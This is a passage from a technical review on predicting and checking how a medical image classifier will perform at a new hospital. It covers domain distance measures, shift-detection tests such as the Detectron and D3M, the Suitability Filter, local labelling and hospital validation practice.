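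Tran's results don't show how much of this was due to adversarial training. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the five distances had an average AUROC of 0.83 and new domain classifiers scored 0.98 to nearly 1.00, which suggests that adversarial training had hidden much of the domain signal. But that was a single model with 2,048 features and a different training procedure. The 13 models covered three strengths of a penalty that separates lesion features from background features. Changing its strength greatly altered the shape of the feature distribution but barely affected the distance scores or the new classifiers. PAD-UFES was also the domain the encoder was trained against, so the distances might work better on a source not used in training.

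### Models that fail to notice foreign images

Even if domain information doesn't help with diagnosis, a system may need it to detect images from outside its training domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that ordinary training on a single domain can remove this information without anyone intending it. If every training image is a colon slide, knowing that an image is a slide and not an X-ray doesn't help predict the tissue class, so training doesn't favor keeping that information.

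They prove this for an idealised network that minimises

(information kept about the image) − β × (information kept about the label)

where β sets how much the label matters. If the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class, keeping them raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The best network that still predicts the labels therefore discards them completely. Real networks compress less than this, so the proof describes a tendency and not what every trained model will do.

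Yang, Kar and colleagues tested the idea on 11 collections, each from one domain. The table gives results for a network trained to classify colon tissue. The score is the detector's false-positive rate when its true-positive rate is set to 95%, so a perfect detector scores 0 and a useless one scores 95. The foreign images came from eight collections, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The last column gives results for a different task, recognising a type of colon tissue absent from training.

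| Detector | Foreign images | Handwritten digits only | New tissue types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's confidence | 53.0 | 38.2 | 59.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, network's features | 12.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, network's features | 13.2 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2's features | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.4 |
| DINOv2 first, then the network's nearest neighbours | 0.2 | 0.3 | 41.5 |

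The network's own features often failed to separate handwritten digits from colon slides, even though the two look nothing alike. The features still contained some domain information, because distances computed from them did much better than the confidence score. DINOv2, the general-purpose encoder, recognised foreign images almost perfectly but was worse at spotting new types of colon tissue. Using DINOv2 to filter out foreign images and the task network to check the rest worked well for detecting foreign images, with little loss in spotting new tissue types. A task model that ignores which hospital an image came from can therefore be paired with a separate encoder that keeps that information.

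The same team later tried to restore the missing information within the task network (*Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026). The network learns its usual task and also learns to reproduce what is left of DINOv2's features after the directions that distinguish the classes are removed. This remainder mostly describes other aspects of the image. Across eight collections, the added training reduced the false-positive rate for foreign images by 11 to 13 points with three distance-based detectors. Classification accuracy within the training domain stayed the same or rose slightly, but these tests don't show whether keeping domain information would harm accuracy at a new hospital.

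### When the measure becomes the target

Separability can be a useful warning because some of the changes that make a hospital's features different also make its images harder to classify. Training a model to lower the measured separability weakens this connection. The encoder can lower it by learning to ignore the stain, by matching tumour patches from one hospital with normal patches from another, or by hiding the difference between hospitals from one kind of classifier. Only the first is likely to help at a new hospital. Estimates of accuracy can become less reliable for the same reason, as Mishra and Liu's did for networks trained to hide the domain.

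Choosing among saved models can create a milder version of the problem. Suppose a developer has ten versions of an encoder with the same true proxy A-distance, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the developer picks the version with the lowest measured value, that value will be about 0.08 too low on average, so the version will look better than it is. The contrastive fine-tuning study chose its saved versions by the robustness index and acknowledges that this inflates its gains in the index. The CPTAC and gene-activity results are more informative because they were not used to choose the versions.

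Optimising the index also made it less able to distinguish between encoders. Before fine-tuning, the seven encoders had values from 0.47 to 0.86. Afterwards, six of them were between 0.89 and 0.91. In the published values, the index's Spearman correlation with performance on CPTAC was 0.68 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after, so the index hadn't become useless. But with only seven encoders, neither correlation is precise, and CPTAC doesn't measure the loss of performance at a new hospital.

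A developer who has trained a model against a domain classifier, or used the robustness index to choose one, therefore needs a separate test of how it performs at new sites. The best test would use labelled data from a hospital that contributed nothing to training or model selection, because neither the encoder nor the developer's choices could have been fitted to that data.

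## How can the estimate be used as a check before deployment?

A developer can use the distance between hospital C and the source hospitals to decide how much more checking the tumour classifier needs before anyone relies on it there. To interpret the distance, the developer needs to know how much performance the classifier loses at other distances. Until C labels some slides, only the source sites can provide that information.

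1. Before looking at C's data, choose the encoder layer, the distance measure, the batch size and the largest acceptable drop in AUROC.
2. Hold out each source site in turn. Train the classifier on the other sites, measure its drop at the held-out site, and measure that site's distance from the others.
3. Collect an unlabelled batch of the same size from C. Use consecutive patients, because a hand-picked batch may leave out the slides that cause trouble.
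4. Measure C's distance from the source sites. If it is larger than every distance in step 2, skip to labelling, because nothing shows how the classifier performs that far away.
5. Otherwise, fit a line to the distances and drops from step 2 and use it to predict a range for the drop at C.
6. Deploy if the whole range is acceptable, hold back if none of it is, and label a sample of C's slides if the limit falls inside the range.

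Betthauser and colleagues propose a version of the check that doesn't use a fitted line. In one of their two tests, they use a performance criterion to set a boundary in feature space, then check new datasets against it.

### An example with five source sites

Suppose the developer has five source sites with the following proxy A-distances and drops. The last column shows the drop predicted for each site by a line fitted to the other four.

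| Held-out site | Distance | Drop in AUROC | Predicted from the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.069 |

The line through all five points is

drop = −0.025 + 0.077 × distance

C's distance is 1.2, so the predicted drop is 0.067. The 95% prediction interval is

0.067 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

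where n is the number of sites, x is C's distance, x̄ is the average distance of the source sites, s is the typical scatter around the line (0.013), and t is 3.18 for five sites. The interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.12.

If the largest acceptable drop is 0.05, the limit falls inside the interval and the developer has to label some of C's slides. With these five sites, the same would be true at any distance they cover, because the interval always includes 0.05. Its upper end is 0.058 at a distance of 0.4, and its lower end is 0.035 at 1.5. With 20 sites and the same scatter and spread of distances, the developer could deploy at 0.4, where the upper end would be 0.035, and hold back at 1.5, where the lower end would be 0.060. At 1.2 the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.10, so the developer would still have to label some slides.

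The interval also assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the scatter around it is bell-shaped and equally wide at every distance, and that C is the same kind of hospital as the others. Five sites are too few to check these assumptions. The correlation in the table is 0.94, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to nearly 1. The prediction also depends heavily on site 5. Without it, the predicted drop at C is 0.053 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.12.

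The developer can also make a cruder argument without the line. If C is another draw from the same population of hospitals as the five source sites, its drop will exceed the largest source drop about one time in six. The developer would need 19 source sites to reduce that chance to one in twenty. By the same reasoning, C will be further away than all five source sites about one time in six, even if nothing is unusual about it.

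The distance has its own measurement error. At a distance of 1.2, the domain classifier is 80% accurate, and with 200 independent held-out images the 95% interval for the distance is about 0.98 to 1.42. This uncertainty alone can change the predicted drop by up to 0.017 in either direction. With 2,000 images, the interval would narrow to about ±0.07.

The example is also easier than pathology data usually are. If all the hospitals have proxy A-distances near the upper limit of 2, the distances vary almost too little to fit a line, and a distance without an upper limit may be more useful. Even a good fit across real datasets can leave errors more than half as large as the average drop, as in the echocardiography regression.

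### Tests for any shift

Many published methods instead test whether the target data differ from the source data at all. *Failing Loudly*, a 2018 study by Rabanser and colleagues, compared several of these tests on small photographs and images of handwritten digits. The researchers simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and the removal of one class, then tried to detect them using 10 to 10,000 target images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

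The best method used the outputs of the existing image classifier. For each class, it compared the predicted probabilities on source and target images using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Each class adds another chance of a false alarm, so the method used a stricter threshold for each test. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

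| Method and shifts | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier outputs, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier outputs, large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier outputs, small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Domain classifier, all shifts | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer. It had to learn the difference between the domains from half of the images and was tested on the other half, while the other method used an already trained network.

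Rabanser and colleagues also tested MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution, and detected a shift. Many of the most unusual images were 6s, and the training 6s leaned slightly further to the right on average than the test 6s. A separate test on the 6s alone gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the difference was real, but it did not harm the digit classifier. In another example, the source and target images showed the same objects from opposite sides. The tests detected this shift easily, and accuracy again did not suffer.

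With enough slides, a test of this kind would flag almost every new hospital. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target. They found that labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images could give a good approximation of the target accuracy. These images are the least like the source and may be harder to classify than a typical image from C. They are useful for finding problems, but a random sample gives a fairer estimate of accuracy.

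*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a much faster test of this kind. The method calculates in advance how many source images should exceed certain confidence thresholds, then raises an alarm if a batch of new images violates those limits. It doesn't go through the source data again for every batch, and the paper reports that it needs about 100,000 times less computing time than earlier methods.

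### Tests for a harmful shift

The Detectron is an attempt to detect only shifts that could make a classifier unreliable. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained classifiers to contradict the deployed one at C, like the critic described earlier. With 20 unlabelled patches from C, the test works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed one. Reward it for labelling the source patches correctly and for contradicting the deployed classifier on C's patches. Each of C's patches has a weight of 1/21, so contradicting all 20 counts for less than getting one more source patch right.
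2. Set aside the patches on which the new classifier disagreed, and train another on the rest. Stop after five classifiers. The disagreement rate is the share of the 20 patches that any of them contradicted.
3. Repeat the process 100 times with batches of 20 unseen source patches in place of C's.
4. Raise an alarm if the rate for C is higher than 95% of the rates for the source batches.

For example, the test raises an alarm if the new classifiers contradict 12 of C's 20 patches but rarely contradict more than 4 of 20 source patches.

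The table shows how often this test and an ordinary domain classifier each raised an alarm in 100 trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect new photographs in the same way as those in CIFAR-10. The heart disease data are patient records from several countries.

| Data and method | 10 samples | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1, Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
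| CIFAR-10.1, domain classifier | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Camelyon17, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Camelyon17, domain classifier | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Heart disease, domain classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% |

A second version of the Detectron measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are instead of counting disagreements. It did better on the heart disease data, detecting the shift in 88% of trials with 20 samples and in every trial with 50.

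These results were impressive for so few samples, but accuracy fell substantially in all three datasets, so they don't show how often the Detectron would flag a harmless shift. The 5% false-alarm rate applies when the data have not changed at all.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tested D3M, a successor to the Detectron, on both kinds of shift. The Detectron needs the original training data, which is awkward if C can't access A's and B's slides, and it has to train new classifiers for every batch. D3M instead trains the deployed model with a last layer that represents many plausible sets of weights. It samples alternative predictions from that layer and records their largest disagreement with the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is unusually high compared with the disagreement on batches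 of source data.

D3M was tested on a model that used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. When the model was trained on records from before 2018 and tested on later ones, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When it was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and other age groups were added to the test data, its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods tested all detected the change.

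D3M's results varied more with small samples. With 50 heart disease records, it detected the shift in 69% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. On Camelyon17, it detected the shift in 89% of trials with 10 images and 99% with 50. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the Detectron figures in their comparison match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate, so the comparison probably favors D3M.

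*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a new objective for training the Detectron's classifiers to disagree, and tests it on heart disease data with five levels of severity. With only two classes, the new objective is equivalent to the old one, so it would make no difference to a classifier that chooses between tumour and normal.

### Requiring evidence that the model is good enough

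All these tests are less likely to raise an alarm when the batch is small. A developer who treats the absence of an alarm as approval is therefore more likely to approve the model for a hospital that sends ten slides than for one that sends a thousand.

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, reverse the burden of proof. Their method assumes that the model is too inaccurate at C unless the data provide enough evidence otherwise:

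1. Choose the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, m.
2. On labelled source images that the model didn't train on, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether each answer is correct. Its inputs are 12 measures of the model's outputs, such as its confidence and the gap between its top two classes.
3. Use the regression to estimate average accuracy on other source images and on C's unlabelled images.
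4. Test whether C's estimated accuracy is at most m below the source's. If the evidence is strong enough, the result is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

The filter was tested on satellite images from different years and regions, with m set to zero. When the model's true accuracy on the user images was more than 3 percentage points lower than on the source images, the filter never marked the model as suitable. When it was more than 3 points higher, the filter marked the model as suitable over 80% of the time. These figures come from nearly 29,000 experiments, but the experiments reuse the same 46 batches of user images with three trained models and different subsets of the source data, so they are much less informative than 29,000 separate deployments would be.

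The test limits false approvals only if the regression's estimates are as accurate at C as at the source, and checking that requires labels from C. Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample and correcting the margin:

m′ = m + (overestimate on the source) − (overestimate at C)

Suppose the acceptable loss is 5 points, and the regression overestimates accuracy by 1 point on source images and by 4 points at C. The corrected margin is 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points, so C's estimated accuracy can be at most 2 points below the source's. The filter also doesn't account for changes in the label mix.

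A hospital worried about missed tumours may care more about sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds, than about accuracy, and a good estimate of accuracy does not guarantee a good estimate of sensitivity. In classification tasks, estimates from MOVAL, the tool from Li and colleagues, were off by an average of 3 points for accuracy, 16 points for sensitivity and 24 points for precision. Most of these tests used artificially corrupted photographs, so the errors on medical images could be quite different.

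### Identifying the type of shift

If the developer knows what kind of shift has occurred, they may be able to correct for it. A different label mix may only require adjusting the model's probabilities or its threshold, while a different scanner may require changes to the images or the model. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the wrong correction can make performance worse. Their method distinguishes the two in medical images without labels from the new site:

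1. Compare C's images with a reference set, using both features and the disease classifier's outputs. Continue if either comparison finds a significant difference.
2. Estimate C's label mix from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set to match that mix. If half of the reference images show tumour and the estimate for C is 10%, keep all the normal images and about one in nine of the tumour images.
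4. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the shift to the label mix.
5. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, the label mix has changed as well.

With 500 new images, the method correctly identified changes in the label mix 85% of the time and changes of scanner or dataset 89% of the time, on average. It needed 1,000 images to recognise 85% of the time that both had changed. The reference sets had 1,000 to 2,000 images, or 1,000 exams for mammograms. When there was no shift, the false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%, except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

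A new scanner can also change the classifier's outputs much as a new label mix would, so the estimate in step 2 can be wrong. The method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population either, and it doesn't measure whether performance has fallen.

If only the label mix has changed, the developer may not need labelled images from C. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) describes a correction that requires only an estimate of how common each class will be, which a hospital might be able to get from its records.

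When the developer knows the cause of a shift, they can also try to reproduce it. Leest and colleagues recreate an observed shift in labelled data, then measure how the model performs. They treat changes in the population separately from faults in the data pipeline, and in tests with simulated faults, this separation generally improved their estimates of current performance. For the tumour classifier, the developer could give labelled slides from A and B the same tint as C's, although this would miss anything else that C's scanner changes.

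### Repeated tests and the cost of holding back

A developer who repeats a test after deployment will get more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% even if nothing changes. Sequential methods such as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* limit the chance of a false alarm as data keep arriving, and are designed to detect a harmful shift as early as possible.

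A false alarm before deployment can also harm patients. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of a model that passes their test for hospitals B and C but not D. If the model is useful, patients at D may receive worse care without it. They argue that such tests shouldn't become an excuse for not collecting more varied training data.

### Comparison with labelling a local sample

Labelling some of C's slides takes pathologists' time but requires far fewer assumptions. Suppose the true AUROC at C is 0.88 and the developer obtains labels for 100 patients with tumour and 100 without. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is then about ±0.05, by a standard approximation. This estimate is as precise as the prediction from five source sites, and it doesn't depend on C resembling them.

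The number of labels needed to check accuracy depends on how large a drop the developer needs to detect. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate on source patches and the developer accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. If accuracy at C has fallen to 80%, the developer will detect the drop 59% of the time with 20 labelled patches from different patients, and 95% of the time with 50. If accuracy has fallen only to 90%, the developer will detect the drop about 86% of the time with 200 such patches.

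The Detectron's ability to work with 20 to 50 unlabelled samples is therefore a limited advantage. If a shift is severe enough for the Detectron to find with so few samples, labelling the same 50 would often reveal it too, and would also measure its size. Unlabelled methods are more useful when labels take months to arrive, when experts are scarce, or when a developer has to check many models at many hospitals. Rare diseases also make labelling more work. If a tenth of C's patients have tumours, finding 100 of them means checking about 1,000 patients.

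Labels can also reveal a change in the labelling rule, which unlabelled data cannot show. *CalibCause* (2026) took models that grade diabetic eye disease and tested them on EyePACS, a dataset left out of their training. It measured agreement with the human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The main model scored 0.524, compared with 0.746 when its training data included EyePACS. The researchers then used 200 labelled EyePACS images to adjust the model's cut-offs between grades, and its score rose to 0.597. The same adjustment raised the score of the model trained with EyePACS by only 0.011, so part of the loss probably came from EyePACS graders using different cut-offs.

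The labels also changed which model looked best. Of three models trained without EyePACS, the plain baseline scored highest before the adjustment and lowest after.

The developer should use separate labels for adjusting a model and for testing it. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), which describes a system for adapting medical imaging models to new hospitals, warns that a model adapted with only a few labeled images can score well on those images yet do worse than the original model on the hospital's other images.

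### Checks that hospitals use

Guidance on medical AI generally favours local testing. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) states that formal assessment still requires data from the target population, because good results on different data may be due to chance. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for managing AI safety in radiology, recommends testing each model on a representative dataset from the hospital before use. It says that testing by hand for every model and site would often take too much clinical time and money, and suggests automated checks for shifts in the images as one way to reduce the work.

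*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) notes that reporting standards specify what a validation study must disclose, but not how a hospital should estimate the reliability of a model developed elsewhere.

In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe their software, which six Canadian hospitals and research centres have installed to run AI models on medical images inside each institution. Before clinicians see a model's results, the model has to pass a period of "silent" testing, in which it analyses real patients' images without showing anyone its output. The platform also logs every input, so staff can monitor whether the images are changing.

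In one study, a model used X-ray videos of the heart's arteries to estimate how well the heart pumps. The researchers compared its estimates with heart ultrasounds from 207 patients at two hospitals. Each ultrasound had to take place within seven days of the X-ray, and the model's measured performance was lower when the gap exceeded two days. Results from other tests can therefore serve as labels, but only if the patient's condition hasn't changed between the tests.

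Clinicians' feedback is a less reliable substitute. At one hospital, 78% of 638 ratings were positive, but the ratings covered only 15% of the reports. Clinicians reviewed flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the ratings give a biased estimate of accuracy.

Kadoury and colleagues describe local validation and monitoring of the images, which are related to this check, but they don't give an example of a hospital deciding whether to deploy a model by measuring how well the model's features separate the hospital's data from the training sites' data.
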